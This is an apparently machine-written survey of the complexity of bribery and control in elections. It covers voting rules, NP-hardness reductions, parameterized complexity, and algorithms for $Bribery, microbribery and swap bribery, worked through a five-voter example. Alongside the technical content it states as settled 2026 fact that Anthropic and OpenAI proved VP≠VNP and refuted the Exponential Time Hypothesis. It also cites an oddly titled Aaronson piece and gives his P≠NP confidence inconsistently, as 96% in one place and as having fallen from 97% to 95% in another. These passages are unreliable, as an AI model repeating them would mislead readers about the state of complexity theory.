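# The computational complexity of bribery and control in elections

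## Elections, voting rules and computational difficulty

Researchers in computational social choice, a field that combines computer science and the theory of voting, study how much computation it takes to find the cheapest way to change an election's result. They assume that someone knows every vote in advance, wants a particular candidate to win, and can either pay voters to change their rankings (bribery) or alter who runs and who votes (control). If a successful plan exists, a computer can find it by trying every possible plan, though the number of plans grows very quickly with the size of the election. Some voting rules allow a short calculation instead of this search, but for others nobody knows a fast method, and there is good evidence that none exists.

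The literature separates three kinds of interference. In manipulation, voters misreport their own rankings to get a result they like better. In bribery, an outsider pays voters to change their rankings, while the candidates and the voters stay the same. In control, the organiser of the election, called the chair, changes its structure but not the votes. Faliszewski and Rothe (2016) distinguish control from bribery in this way in *Control and Bribery in Voting*. In *Handbook of Computational Social Choice*, Brandt, Conitzer and colleagues (2016) describe an early example of control from a letter that Pliny the Younger wrote in AD 105. The Roman Senate had to choose between acquitting some prisoners, banishing them and putting them to death. Acquittal had the most supporters but no majority, so a senator who favoured harshness withdrew the death penalty from the vote. Its supporters moved to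 banishment, which then won.

The theory began with Bartholdi, Tovey and Trick (1989), in *The Computational Difficulty of Manipulating an Election*. Economists already knew that, with three or more candidates, a voter can sometimes gain by lying under any rule except a dictatorship. Bartholdi and his co-authors suggested that finding the right lie might take too long to be worth it, though later work has weakened that hope. They showed that under plurality, Borda, maximin and Copeland (all defined below), a manipulator can quickly find a lie that works, if one exists, by putting the favourite first and then filling each lower place with any candidate who can go there without overtaking the favourite. For a version of Copeland with a tie-breaking rule from chess tournaments, they proved the problem NP-complete. The same three authors introduced control in 1992. Faliszewski, Hemaspaandra and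 Hemaspaandra introduced bribery at a conference in 2006, in an early version of *How Hard Is Bribery in Elections?*. In their model, a briber who pays a voter may rewrite the whole vote. Elkind, Faliszewski and Slinko (2009), in *Swap Bribery*, then put a separate price on each exchange of two neighbouring candidates in a ranking, and pointed out that the same mathematics describes a lawful campaign with a limited budget.

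### Rankings and voting rules

An election consists of a set of candidates and a list of voters. Each voter has a ranking, which is a strict order of all the candidates from best to worst, with no ties and nobody left out. A voting rule takes these rankings and returns the set of winners. One small election with four candidates will serve as the running example:

- v1: a > b > p > c
- v2: a > p > b > c
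- v3: b > a > c > p
- v4: p > b > a > c
- v5: b > c > a > p

Here p is the preferred candidate, the one whom the briber or the chair wants to win.

Many rules give candidates points for their positions in each voter's ranking. With m candidates, such a rule has a list of m numbers, none larger than the one before it, and a voter's i-th choice receives the i-th number. Plurality uses (1, 0, …, 0), so only first places count. Veto uses (1, …, 1, 0), so each voter in effect votes against one candidate. Under k-approval the top k candidates get a point each, which makes plurality the same as 1-approval and veto the same as (m − 1)-approval. The Borda rule uses (m − 1, m − 2, …, 0). Approval voting is similar but needs different ballots, on which each voter names a set of acceptable candidates of any size. A ranking does not determine that set, since voter v1 might, with the same ranking, approve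 of a alone or of a, b and p.

Other rules use head-to-head contests between candidates. Write N(x, y) for the number of voters who rank x above y. Candidate x beats y if a strict majority of voters prefers x to y, and a Condorcet winner is a candidate who beats every rival. In the example, b is the Condorcet winner, beating a and p by 3 to 2 and c by 5 to 0. Candidate a beats both p and c by 4 to 1, and p beats c by 3 to 2. A Condorcet winner does not always exist. If three voters hold a > b > c, b > c > a and c > a > b, then a beats b, b beats c and c beats a, each by 2 to 1. Condorcet voting elects the Condorcet winner if there is one and nobody otherwise, so here it returns the empty set.

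Maximin and Copeland elect the Condorcet winner when there is one and still produce a result when there is none. The maximin score of x is the smallest of the numbers N(x, y), which is the number of votes x gets against its strongest head-to-head opponent. The Borda score of x is the sum of the same numbers. Copeland gives a candidate one point for every head-to-head win and α points for every tie, where α is a fixed fraction between 0 and 1. Bartholdi and colleagues defined the Copeland score as wins minus losses, which orders the candidates exactly as α = 1/2 does.

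| Rule | a | b | p | c | Winners |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 | a, b |
| 2-approval | 3 | 4 | 2 | 1 | b |
| Veto | 5 | 5 | 3 | 2 | a, b |
| Borda | 10 | 11 | 6 | 3 | b |
| Maximin | 2 | 3 | 1 | 0 | b |
| Copeland | 2 | 3 | 1 | 0 | b |

With five voters, no head-to-head contest can end in a tie, so α makes no difference here. If v5 did not vote, b would tie with both a and p at 2 to 2, and the Copeland scores would be 2 + α for a, 1 + 2α for b, 1 + α for p and 0 for c. Candidate a would then win alone for any α below 1 but share first place with b at α = 1. A few complexity results for Copeland also hold only for some values of α.

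Finding the winner is quick under all these rules because it takes only counting. It is harder under the rule Charles Dodgson proposed in 1876, which elects the candidate who needs the fewest swaps of neighbouring candidates in the voters' rankings to become a Condorcet winner. *A Richer Understanding of the Complexity of Election Systems* (Faliszewski, Hemaspaandra and colleagues, 2006) surveys the proofs that computing the winner under Dodgson's rule is NP-hard. Under such a rule, a briber could not even check quickly whether a bribe had worked.

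### Ties for first place

Under plurality, a and b tie in the example with two votes each. Both win in the nonunique-winner model, but neither wins in the unique-winner model, which requires a winner to finish strictly ahead of everyone else. The choice of model can affect how many changes an attack requires. If a briber persuades v1 to put p on top, p and b have two votes each and a has one, so p wins in the nonunique-winner model. In the unique-winner model, the briber has to change a second vote.

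Papers on bribery mostly use the nonunique-winner model, and papers on control mostly use the unique-winner model. Faliszewski and colleagues attribute this largely to taste and to the choices made in the founding papers. Brandt and colleagues report that the complexity of control is usually the same in both models and that the proofs need only small adjustments. Still, a theorem about one model does not automatically carry over to the other.

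### P, NP and reductions

Complexity theory deals mainly with yes-or-no questions, so the problem is to decide whether some bribery costing at most B makes p win, rather than to find the cheapest bribery. The lowest cost can still be found by repeating the question with different values of B. If prices are whole numbers and the lowest cost is below a million, twenty questions are enough, because each halves the remaining range.

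The class P contains the yes-or-no problems that an algorithm can solve in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps is at most a constant times a fixed power of the input's length. NP (for "nondeterministic polynomial time") contains the problems where a yes answer comes with evidence that an algorithm can check in polynomial time. Bribery under the rules above is in NP. The evidence is the list of new votes, which an algorithm can check by adding up the prices and recounting. Every problem in P is also in NP. Most researchers believe that some problems in NP are not in P, so that some answers are easy to check but hard to find, though nobody has proved it. The question was still open on 24 November 2026, the day after Anthropic and OpenAI released proofs of its best-known algebraic counterpart, Valiant's conjecture that VP and VNP differ. In *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*,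 the computer scientist Aaronson (2026) put his confidence that P and NP differ at 96%.

Nobody has yet proved that any NP problem lies outside P, so researchers compare problems with one another. A many-one reduction from problem A to problem B is a polynomial-time procedure that turns each instance of A into an instance of B with the same answer. Any fast algorithm for B then gives a fast algorithm for A, so B is at least as hard as A. To show that a bribery problem is hard, one therefore reduces a known hard problem to it, not the reverse. A problem is NP-hard if every problem in NP reduces to it, and NP-complete if it is also in NP. Because reductions can be chained, reducing one NP-complete problem to a new problem is enough to prove the new problem NP-hard.

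For elections the usual starting point is Exact Cover by 3-Sets. As Elkind and colleagues state it, an instance has a ground set of 3K elements and a family of M subsets, each with exactly three elements. The question is whether some K of the subsets together contain every element. Because K triples have only 3K places between them, the chosen subsets cannot overlap, and that is why the cover is "exact". Take K = 2, the elements 1 to 6, and the subsets

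- S₁ = {1, 2, 3}
- S₂ = {2, 4, 5}
- S₃ = {4, 5, 6}
- S₄ = {1, 5, 6}

The answer is yes, because S₁ and S₃ together cover every element. Without S₃ the answer is no. S₁ and S₂ share the element 2, S₁ and S₄ share 1, and S₂ and S₄ share 5, so each pair misses at least one element. Anyone can check an example this small by hand, but with 60 subsets and K = 20 there are about 4 × 10¹⁵ selections to try.

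The simplest reduction from Exact Cover by 3-Sets is to Set Cover, which asks whether k of the given subsets, which may have any size, cover the ground set. The reduction keeps the same subsets and sets k = K, so Exact Cover by 3-Sets is a special case of Set Cover, and Set Cover is therefore NP-hard. Reductions to election problems are more elaborate, but in many of them elements become candidates and subsets become voters. The budget allows the briber or the chair to act on only K of those voters, and the scores are arranged so that p wins only if the K voters correspond to an exact cover. Most of the work is in adding other voters to give the candidates the right starting scores.

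### Parameters

NP-hardness concerns the worst case over all inputs, so it does not distinguish an election with four candidates and a million voters from one with forty candidates and seven judges. Parameterized complexity makes such distinctions by choosing a number k in the input, called the parameter, and asking whether the problem can be solved in time polynomial in the input size, apart from a factor that depends only on k. In bribery, k can be the number of candidates, the number of voters, the budget or the number of swaps. Dorn and Schlotter (2010), in *Multivariate Complexity Analysis of Swap Bribery*, applied this approach to swap bribery under k-approval and found that some parameters make the problem tractable and others do not.

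A problem is fixed-parameter tractable, or FPT, with respect to a parameter k if an algorithm solves it in time f(k) times a polynomial in the input size. The function f may grow arbitrarily fast, but it must not depend on the input size. A standard example from graph theory is Vertex Cover, the problem of deciding whether a network of points and links has k points that together touch every link. An algorithm can pick any link that no chosen point touches and try both of its ends, since at least one must be in the solution. Each attempt succeeds or fails after at most k choices, so there are at most 2^k attempts, and the search takes roughly 2^k·n steps on an input of size n.

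By comparison, trying every set of k points takes about n^k steps. At k = 10 and n = 1,000, 2^k·n is 1,024,000 and n^k is 10³⁰. A machine doing a billion steps a second finishes the first in about a millisecond and the second in some 30 trillion years. For every fixed k, however, n^k is a polynomial in n. Problems with algorithms of this kind, where the exponent may grow with the parameter, form the class XP. Deciding whether a network can be coloured with k colours so that linked points differ is NP-complete even at k = 3, so this problem lies outside XP unless P equals NP.

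Kernels offer another way to see fixed-parameter tractability. A kernel is the instance left after a polynomial-time procedure has shrunk the original, without changing its answer, until its size depends only on k. In Vertex Cover, a point with more than k links has to be in the solution, since otherwise all its neighbours would have to be, and there are too many of them. The procedure takes that point, lowers k by one, and repeats. Once no such point is left, k points can touch at most k² links, so if more than k² remain the answer is no. For k = 10 that leaves at most 100 links, however large the original network was. In election problems, often only part of the instance can be shrunk in this way. Bredereck, Chen and colleagues (2015), in *Prices Matter for the Parameterized Complexity of Shift Bribery*, study a briber who may only move p upwards. For the Borda rule, with the total number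 of places p moves as the parameter, they reduce the numbers of candidates and voters to values that depend only on the parameter. They call the result a partial kernel because the prices and the budget can stay arbitrarily large.

To show that a problem is probably not FPT, researchers again use reductions, but the new parameter must depend only on the old one. A reduction from Clique to Vertex Cover shows why this condition is needed. A network with n points has a clique of k points, all linked to one another, exactly when the network with links and gaps exchanged has a vertex cover of n − k points. This is a valid many-one reduction, but n − k can be large even when k is small, and the algorithm for Vertex Cover is fast only when its parameter is small. Clique seems to be hard in a way that Vertex Cover is not, although both are NP-complete.

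The class W[1] consists of the problems that reduce to Clique under the stricter condition, and W[2] of those that reduce to Set Cover, in each case with the solution size as the parameter. They form part of a chain,

FPT ⊆ W[1] ⊆ W[2] ⊆ … ⊆ XP.

A problem is W[1]-hard if Clique reduces to it in this way and W[2]-hard if Set Cover does. An FPT algorithm for any W[1]-hard problem would give one for Clique and every other problem in W[1]. The belief that no such algorithm exists is a stronger assumption than P ≠ NP, because if P equalled NP, Clique would be solvable in polynomial time.

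That belief lost one of its supports in October 2026, when OpenAI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis. Anthropic (2026) gave its own proof in *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT*. The hypothesis held that 3-SAT, the prototypical NP-complete problem of satisfying a logical formula built from three-part clauses, needs time 2^(cn) for some constant c > 0, where n is the number of variables. It implied that no algorithm could find a clique of size k in time f(k)·n^o(k), which would put Clique outside FPT (Computational Complexity, *The Exponential Time Refutation*, 2026). The refutation does not supply an FPT algorithm for Clique, so W[1]-hardness remains evidence of difficulty, but that evidence now rests on the long failure to find such an algorithm. NP-hardness results never depended on the hypothesis, and Aaronson lowered his confidence in P ≠ NP only from 97% to 95% on the news. Nothing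 changes for actual computers either, because OpenAI's algorithm amounts to exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, as Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*.

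## Bribery with one price per voter

In Faliszewski and Hemaspaandra's model, the briber may rewrite the whole ballot of any voter he pays, so he must choose both whom to pay and how they will vote. The basic problem, called bribery, is to decide whether candidate p can win after the briber changes at most k votes. In $Bribery, every voter has a price, and the briber can spend at most B in total. Both problems also have a weighted form, in which a voter of weight w counts as w identical voters. Weighted bribery still limits only the number of voters paid, regardless of their weights. Weighted $Bribery gives each voter both a weight and a price. An algorithm for it would also solve the other three problems, since they are the special cases in which all weights, all prices, or both equal 1. The results below use the nonunique-winner model unless otherwise noted.

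### Plurality

A greedy algorithm solves bribery under plurality. If p is not yet a winner, the algorithm picks any current winner, bribes one of that candidate's supporters to vote for p, and recounts. It stops when p wins or when it has made k changes. No single change can do more, because each one takes a vote from a leader and gives it to p. In the five-voter election, where a and b have two votes each and p has one, the algorithm can pick a and bribe v1, which leaves p tied with b for first place.

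This method fails when voters have prices, since a leader's supporters may cost far more than anyone else's. The algorithm for $Bribery instead fixes the number r of votes that p should end up with. It buys the cheapest supporters of each rival with more than r votes until that rival has r left. If p still has fewer than r votes, it buys the cheapest remaining voters, whichever candidate they support. It repeats this for every r from 0 to the number of voters and keeps the cheapest bribery that succeeds. Suppose v1 and v2 each ask for 5, v3 asks for 4 and v5 asks for 3. With r = 2, no rival has to lose a vote, so the briber only needs to buy v5, for 3. With r = 1, a and b must each lose a supporter, which costs 8.

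Similar care is needed when voters have weights but no prices, because bribing the heaviest voter is not always best. If a has two supporters of weight 4, b has one of weight 5 and p has one of weight 2, bribing the heaviest voter leaves p with 7 and a with 8, while bribing one of a's supporters makes p win with 6. Trying every r would take too long because weights can be very large. It is enough to try the totals a rival could have after losing some of its heaviest supporters, and there are only polynomially many.

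When voters have both weights and prices, the problem becomes NP-complete even for two candidates. The proof reduces from Partition, the NP-complete problem of deciding whether a list of whole numbers with total 2S splits into two parts with equal sums. Each number becomes a voter whose weight and price both equal that number. All the voters prefer the other candidate, c, to p, and the budget is S. To tie with c, p needs weight S, which costs the briber the whole budget. The briber can buy exactly that weight only if some of the numbers add up to S. With the numbers 7, 5, 4 and 2, the budget is 9, and the briber buys the voters of weight 7 and 2. With 7, 5, 4 and 4, the budget is 10, but the briber can buy a weight of at most 9, so p loses by 9 to 11.

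This hardness depends on both the prices and the weights being large. If either are small enough to write in unary, the problem is in P. When prices are small, for instance, there are few possible sums of money, so an algorithm can tabulate the greatest weight that each sum buys. Faliszewski and Hemaspaandra point out that voters set the prices themselves and may often ask for little. I therefore don't think the NP-completeness of weighted $Bribery protects plurality elections much.

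A briber who fears exposure might avoid buying votes for p and only move votes among p's rivals. Faliszewski and Hemaspaandra call this negative bribery. The problem stays in P when voters have prices but no weights, but it is NP-complete when they have weights but no prices, because the briber may have to move exactly half of a leader's weight to another candidate, which amounts to solving Partition. No negative bribery works in the five-voter election, because a and b each have one vote more than p, and only c can gain a vote without overtaking p, and it can gain only one.

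### Scoring rules with weights

For rules that give points by position, the same paper settles every case at once. Its theorems concern one fixed list of points (α₁, …, αₘ), and therefore a fixed number m of candidates:

- Weighted $Bribery is in P if α₁ = αₘ, and NP-complete otherwise.
- Weighted bribery is in P if α₂ = α₃ = … = αₘ, and NP-complete otherwise.
- $Bribery without weights is in P for every list.

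Weighted $Bribery is hard for every scoring rule except those with α₁ = αₘ, which nobody would use because they always give every candidate the same score. For three candidates, the theorems give the following results.

| Rule | $Bribery | Weighted bribery | Weighted $Bribery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality (1, 0, 0) | P | P | NP-complete |
| Veto (1, 1, 0) | P | NP-complete | NP-complete |
| Borda (2, 1, 0) | P | NP-complete | NP-complete |

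Weights make bribery computationally harder than prices do because a voter's weight still matters after the bribe. A price matters only until the briber pays it, and all the paid voters are then interchangeable. With m candidates there are only m! possible rankings, so a plan for $Bribery only has to specify how many voters to buy from each ranking (always the cheapest) and how many to assign to each ranking afterwards. With n voters there are at most about n^(2·m!) such plans, so an algorithm can try them all in polynomial time when m is fixed. For four candidates, however, this bound is already n⁴⁸, so the theorem does not provide a practical program.

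The hardness proofs reduce from manipulation, where the input says which voters may change their votes. Edith and Lane Hemaspaandra had already shown that weighted manipulation is NP-complete unless α₂ = … = αₘ. With prices, the reduction simply makes manipulators cost 0 and everyone else cost 1, and sets the budget to 0. Without prices, the briber could pay voters who aren't manipulators, so the proof uses elections in which each manipulator weighs at least twice as much as any other voter and starts with p in last place. Taking αₘ = 0, bribing a non-manipulator of weight w improves p's score relative to any rival by at most 2α₁w. Bribing a manipulator instead improves it by at least that much, so the briber can do just as well by bribing only manipulators.

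For a fixed number of candidates, all these problems become easy again when the weights are small, even with prices. Bribery under veto or Borda remains hard when only the prices are small, because weights alone make it hard. Without weights, veto bribery is in P for any number of candidates. A greedy method solves it by bribing voters who veto p to veto the candidate with the fewest vetoes instead. In the five-voter election, v3 and v5 veto p and nobody vetoes a or b, so the briber must bribe both v3 and v5.

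### Approval, Borda and Copeland

When k is a small constant, the briber can try every set of k voters and treat each set as manipulators. In the five-voter election under Borda, changing one vote is enough, that of v3, who ranks b > a > c > p. Without this vote, a and b have 8 points each, p has 6 and c has 2. Ranking p first brings p to 9. Second place would bring a or b to 10, so c goes there. The new vote p > c > a > b leaves p and a tied for first place with 9 points each, while b has 8 and c has 4.

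If k can grow with the election, there are too many sets of voters to try, and choosing among them can be hard even when it is obvious how the bribed voters should vote. In approval voting, the clearest case, manipulators do best by approving of p and nobody else, yet Faliszewski and Hemaspaandra prove that bribery is NP-complete by a reduction from Exact Cover by 3-Sets.

The instance from the previous section, with the elements 1 to 6 and the subsets {1, 2, 3}, {2, 4, 5}, {4, 5, 6} and {1, 5, 6}, illustrates the reduction. Each element becomes a candidate, and each subset becomes a voter who approves of its three elements. Another 18 voters each approve of a single element, bringing every element to 5 approvals, and two voters approve only of p. The briber may change two votes, which can raise p to 4 approvals at most, so each of the six elements has to lose an approval. Bribing two voters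 can achieve this only if their subsets do not overlap. Paying the voters for {1, 2, 3} and {4, 5, 6} to approve only of p leaves all seven candidates with 4 approvals, while bribing any other pair leaves some element with 5.

Manipulation can also be harder than bribery. Faliszewski and Hemaspaandra construct an artificial voting rule for which manipulation is NP-complete and bribery is in P, so neither problem is always the harder one.

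In 2008, Brelsford, Faliszewski and colleagues proved in *Approximability of Manipulating Elections* that Borda bribery is NP-complete when the number of candidates is unbounded, even if every voter has weight 1 and price 1. They reduce from a version of exact cover with n elements, in which each set has four elements and each element belongs to three sets. The elements become candidates, and each set becomes a voter who ranks its four elements first, then n⁴ padding candidates, then the other elements, then more padding, and finally p, the candidate the briber wants to win. An element therefore gets far more points from the voters for its own three sets than from the other voters. The briber may change n/4 votes, and the padding is just large enough that p catches up with an element only if the briber changes one of those three votes. Each vote favours four elements, so n/4 changed votes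 can cover all n elements only if their sets form an exact cover. Brelsford and colleagues also show that the version with prices is hard to approximate.

Faliszewski, Hemaspaandra and colleagues proved in *Llull and Copeland Voting Computationally Resist Bribery and Control* (2008) that Copeland elections also resist bribery for every rational α from 0 to 1. One of their reductions, for the unique-winner model, turns an exact-cover instance with 3K elements into an election with an odd number of voters, so no contest ends in a tie and α has no effect. The candidates are the briber's preferred candidate p, the 3K elements, and two others, u and v. Initially, p loses to u and v by 2K − 1 votes each and to each element by one vote. Candidate u beats everyone else by such large margins that p can finish alone in first place only by beating every rival.

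The briber may change K votes, and each change shifts the margin of a contest by at most two. For p to overtake u and v, the briber has to use all K changes on voters who rank both above p. Among those voters, only those who represent subsets rank any elements above p, and each ranks just three above p. For p to overtake all 3K elements as well, the chosen subsets have to form an exact cover.

### Paying for part of a vote

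All these results assume that a small change to a vote costs as much as a complete rewrite. To rank p first in the five-voter election, v2 only has to swap a and p at the top, while v5 has to move p up from last place past three candidates. Both voters can still have the same price in this model. Faliszewski (2007), in *Nonuniform Bribery*, describes a voter with the ranking a > b > c > d who likes a and b almost equally and cannot stand c or d. Such a voter might put b first for a small sum but would not put c first for any money, and a single price cannot represent that difference. A later variant, in *Frugal Bribery in Voting* (2015), restricts the briber to voters who already prefer p to the current winner, which would rule out buying v3 under Borda.

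Faliszewski's remedy, nonuniform bribery, applies to rules under which voters give points to candidates. Each voter has a separate price for moving one point from any given candidate to any other. For example, setting a very high price for moving points to p reproduces negative bribery. The problem is in P under plurality, veto, approval and k-approval when voters are unweighted, but NP-complete even under plurality when they have weights.

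The algorithm relies on minimum-cost flow, a standard problem about a network of one-way channels, each with a capacity and a price per unit. The task is to send a given amount from a source to a sink at the lowest total price, and known algorithms solve it in polynomial time. In Faliszewski's network the units are points. Each point starts at the candidate to whom the voter currently gives it, and moving it to another candidate costs the voter's price. The points then flow into the candidates' totals. For each possible number K, the algorithm caps every total at K and looks for a flow that gives p exactly K points, which makes p a winner.

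Bribery in approval voting is NP-complete when the briber pays for each voter, but it is in P when the briber pays for each approval added or withdrawn, because changes for one candidate then no longer affect the cost of changes for another. The algorithm tries each possible final score for p, buys the cheapest extra approvals needed to reach it, and then buys the cheapest withdrawals for every rival still ahead. In the exact-cover election above, where p has 2 approvals and each element has 5, the briber buys 3 more approvals for p, regardless of how the subsets overlap.

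### Microbribery of Copeland elections

Faliszewski, Hemaspaandra and colleagues applied the same idea to Copeland elections. In microbribery, the briber pays for each pair of candidates on which a voter reverses a preference. These payments are independent only if a voter can reverse any pair without changing the others, even if the result is a cycle. Faliszewski and colleagues defend cyclic preferences with the example of a man in a hurry. He prefers a diner to fast food, and a fancy restaurant to a diner, because each time the better food is worth a slightly longer wait. But he prefers fast food to the fancy restaurant, because that wait is too long.

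With an odd number of voters, no contest is tied, so each gives one point to its winner. In the five-voter election, b has 3 points, a has 2, p has 1 and c has none. Reversing a contest moves one point from the winner to the loser and requires reversing just enough voters' preferences between the two to give the loser three votes.

| Contest | Result | Reversals needed |
|---|---|---|
| b against a | 3 to 2 | 1 |
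| b against p | 3 to 2 | 1 |
| b against c | 5 to 0 | 3 |
| a against p | 4 to 1 | 2 |
| a against c | 4 to 1 | 2 |
| p against c | 3 to 2 | 1 |

The flow network has a node for each candidate. The source sends each candidate its present score. For each contest, an edge of capacity 1 runs from the winner to the loser, with the price given in the table. An edge of capacity T runs from each candidate to the sink, so no candidate can finish with more than T points. The edge from p to the sink is free, while the other edges to the sink carry a surcharge larger than the cost of any microbribery. A cheapest flow therefore sends as many points as possible through p. If p ends up with T points, p wins, and subtracting the surcharges leaves the cost of the microbribery.

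The algorithm repeats this for each T from 0 to m − 1. Here the network must carry six points, and T = 0 and T = 1 give it too little capacity. With T = 2, one reversal is enough. It moves a point from b to p at a cost of 1, so that a, b and p tie with two points each. With T = 3, p must also take a point from a, which raises the cost to 3.

With an even number of voters, contests can tie, so the value of α matters. When α = 0, a tie gives neither candidate a point, so the network must let a point leave one candidate without reaching the other. When α = 1, the rule that the medieval philosopher Ramon Llull proposed, both candidates get a full point, so the network must count one unit of flow for both. Faliszewski and colleagues build networks for these two cases, which puts constructive microbribery in P for α = 0 and α = 1 with any number of voters. It is also in P for every rational α when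 the number of voters is odd. Their paper leaves open the case of an even number of voters and α strictly between 0 and 1, where a tie would have to split a unit of flow. *Approximation Algorithms for Campaign Management* (2010) gives a polynomial-time algorithm for a special case at every rational α. For the destructive problem, a simpler algorithm works for all rational α.

These algorithms rely on being allowed to create cyclic preferences, which limits their use for ordinary rankings. In the example, one voter has to reverse b and p, and this could be v1, v3 or v5. Changing v1 turns a > b > p > c into a > p > b > c, which is still a ranking. If v3 changes instead, the voter prefers p to b, b to a, a to c and c to p, which is a cycle that no ranking can express. Only neighbouring candidates can change places without affecting any other pair, and in the swap bribery model of Elkind and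 colleagues, the briber pays for each such exchange.

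## Swap bribery: paying for each change in a ranking

Swap bribery can require more changes than microbribery. To reverse b and p in the vote of v3, who ranks b > a > c > p, a microbriber pays for one change. In swap bribery, p has to move up past c and a, or b has to move down past them, before b and p can be swapped, so the briber pays for three swaps.

Elkind and colleagues give each voter vᵢ a price function πᵢ. For every ordered pair of candidates (c, d), πᵢ(c, d) is a non-negative whole number, the amount the voter charges to change … c > d … into … d > c …. Such a swap is admissible if c is immediately above d when the swap is made. An instance of swap bribery consists of an election, a preferred candidate p, a price function for each voter and a budget B. The question is whether some sequence of admissible swaps costs at most B in total and makes p a winner. They use the nonunique-winner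 model. A voter can effectively refuse a swap by charging more than B for it.

### From m! prices to one price per pair

The most general model would let each voter set a separate price for every possible ranking. With ten candidates, each voter would have to list 3,628,800 prices, whereas a swap-bribery price function has 90. Faliszewski and Rothe add that the input would be so large that brute force would solve the problem for most natural voting rules, so studying its complexity would teach us nothing about bribery.

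Elkind and colleagues also considered replacing the list with a procedure that returns the price of any ranking on request. If the prices can be arbitrary, one of the m! possible rankings may be cheap and the rest expensive, and an algorithm may have to check nearly all of them to find the cheap one.

Adding up the prices of single swaps avoids both problems but excludes some plausible voters. A voter who charges a flat 5 for any change, as in $Bribery, does not fit the model, because each single swap would have to cost 5 and two swaps would then cost 10. Swap bribery therefore does not generalise $Bribery. It does allow prices that depend on where candidates stand in the original ranking, since every voter has a separate price function. Koutecký, Melissinos and colleagues (2026), in *Continuous Computational Social Choice*, study prices of this kind, where each swap costs a demotion price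 for the upper candidate's original position plus a promotion price for the lower candidate's. A voter can then charge a lot for displacing the favourite and very little for reordering the bottom of the ranking.

Many different sequences of swaps lead from one ranking to another, but the cheapest is easy to find. Call a pair (c, d) inverted if the old ranking v has c above d and the new ranking w has d above c. Elkind and colleagues prove that a cheapest sequence swaps each inverted pair exactly once and no other pair, so

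cost(v → w) = the sum of π(c, d) over all inverted pairs (c, d).

No sequence of swaps can cost less, because two candidates change their relative order only when they are swapped with each other. Every sequence must therefore swap each inverted pair at least once, and additional swaps can't lower the total because no price is negative.

A sequence that costs no more can be built as follows. If v and w differ, some two neighbours in v form an inverted pair, because otherwise w would rank every candidate above the one that comes next in v, and the two rankings would be the same. Swapping those neighbours removes one inverted pair and leaves the order of every other pair unchanged. Repeating this step turns v into w with one swap for each inverted pair, which is at most m(m − 1)/2 swaps.

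Suppose the briber wants v1 to change a > b > p > c into p > a > c > b. The inverted pairs are (b, p), (a, p) and (b, c). Only b and p can be swapped at first, because the other two pairs are not yet adjacent. Those pairs can then be swapped in either order. If v1 charges 4, 1 and 2 for the three swaps, the new ranking costs 7.

When swaps have different prices, the cheapest way to raise p can involve swapping other candidates first. Suppose v1 ranks a > b > p > c. Under 2-approval, v1 gives p a point once p reaches second place, which takes one swap with b. If v1 charges 10 for that swap but only 1 for swapping a with b and 1 for swapping a with p, the briber can make those two swaps instead and get b > p > a > c for 2.

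### The five-voter election at unit prices

When every swap costs 1, the cost of a new ranking is the number of candidate pairs whose order changes, which is the Kendall tau distance between the old and new rankings. Under plurality, voter v2 ranks a > p > b > c, so swapping a and p puts p on top. Then p and b have two votes each and a has one, so p is a joint winner at a cost of 1.

Borda requires four swaps. Candidate b leads p by 11 points to 6, and each swap moves one point from the candidate who drops to the one who rises. The briber can move p past b and a in v1, past a in v2 and past c in v3. This leaves p and b tied at 10 points, with a at 8 and c at 2.

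Three swaps cannot close b's lead of 5 points. A swap reduces that lead by 2 if p passes b, and by at most 1 otherwise, so p would have to pass b in at least two votes. Voters v2 and v4 already rank p above b. In v1, p is directly below b, so one swap is enough. In v3 and v5, two other candidates stand between them, so p needs at least three swaps to pass b. Passing b in two votes therefore takes at least four swaps.

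The four-swap solution moves only p, and under Borda with unit prices the briber never needs to do anything else. In any successful bribery, the briber can replace the swaps in each vote with the same number of upward moves by p. If p reaches the top of a vote early, the remaining moves go to other votes, and if no vote has room, p is on top everywhere and wins. Every move gives p a point, and in each vote p still passes every rival it passed before, because passing a candidate j places higher takes at least j swaps. The new plan therefore improves p's position against each rival by at least as much as the old one. This argument, which Koutecký and colleagues credit to Baumeister and colleagues, requires all voters to charge the same because it moves swaps from one voter to another.

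Koutecký and colleagues also observe that the cost per voter can fall when the electorate grows, even if the proportions of the different rankings stay the same. Suppose there are four copies of each of the five voters, so that the scores become a 40, b 44, p 24 and c 12. Repeating the old plan four times costs 16. The briber can instead move p past b in all four copies of v1, for 4, and to the top of three of the four copies of v3, for 9. This gives a, b and p 37 points each at a total cost of 13. This plan has no equivalent in the original election, where the briber would have to bribe three quarters of v3.

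In a continuum model, the electorate consists of divisible masses of voters with the same ranking and prices, so the briber can bribe any fraction of a mass. Linear programming then solves Borda swap bribery at unit prices in polynomial time, although the problem is NP-complete for indivisible voters. Only upward moves of the preferred candidate p matter, so with m candidates, each type of voter has at most m possible new rankings and the linear program stays small. With arbitrary swap prices, the problem remains NP-hard even in the continuum model.

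### Matching old votes to new ones

The formula for one vote also helps with whole elections. Suppose the briber has decided which rankings the ballot box should contain, and how many of each, but not which voter should submit which ranking. After the four-swap Borda bribery, the box contains p > a > b > c twice and three other rankings once each. At unit prices, the inverted pairs give these costs:

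| Voter | p > a > b > c (two places) | b > a > p > c | p > b > a > c | b > c > a > p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| v1 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| v2 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| v3 | 4 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| v4 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| v5 | 5 | 2 | 4 | 0 |

Choosing the cheapest ranking for each voter in turn does not minimize the total cost. The cheapest ranking for v1 is b > a > p > c, but giving it to v1 takes the place v3 needs, and the lowest possible total is then 6. The cheapest complete assignment costs 4. It gives v1 and v2 the ranking p > a > b > c, gives v3 the ranking b > a > p > c, and leaves v4 and v5 unchanged.

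Minimum-cost flow finds this assignment without trying every possible one. The source sends one unit to each old vote. An edge of capacity 1 runs from each old vote to each target ranking, and its cost is the price of that change. A zero-cost edge runs from each target ranking to the sink, with capacity equal to the number of copies required. Because all the capacities are whole numbers, some minimum-cost flow never splits a unit, so it assigns every voter to exactly one ranking. The full version of *Swap Bribery* leaves the capacities at the sink unlimited, which would let too many voters end up with the same ranking. The conference version avoids this error by describing the task as a minimum-cost perfect matching between old votes and new ones.

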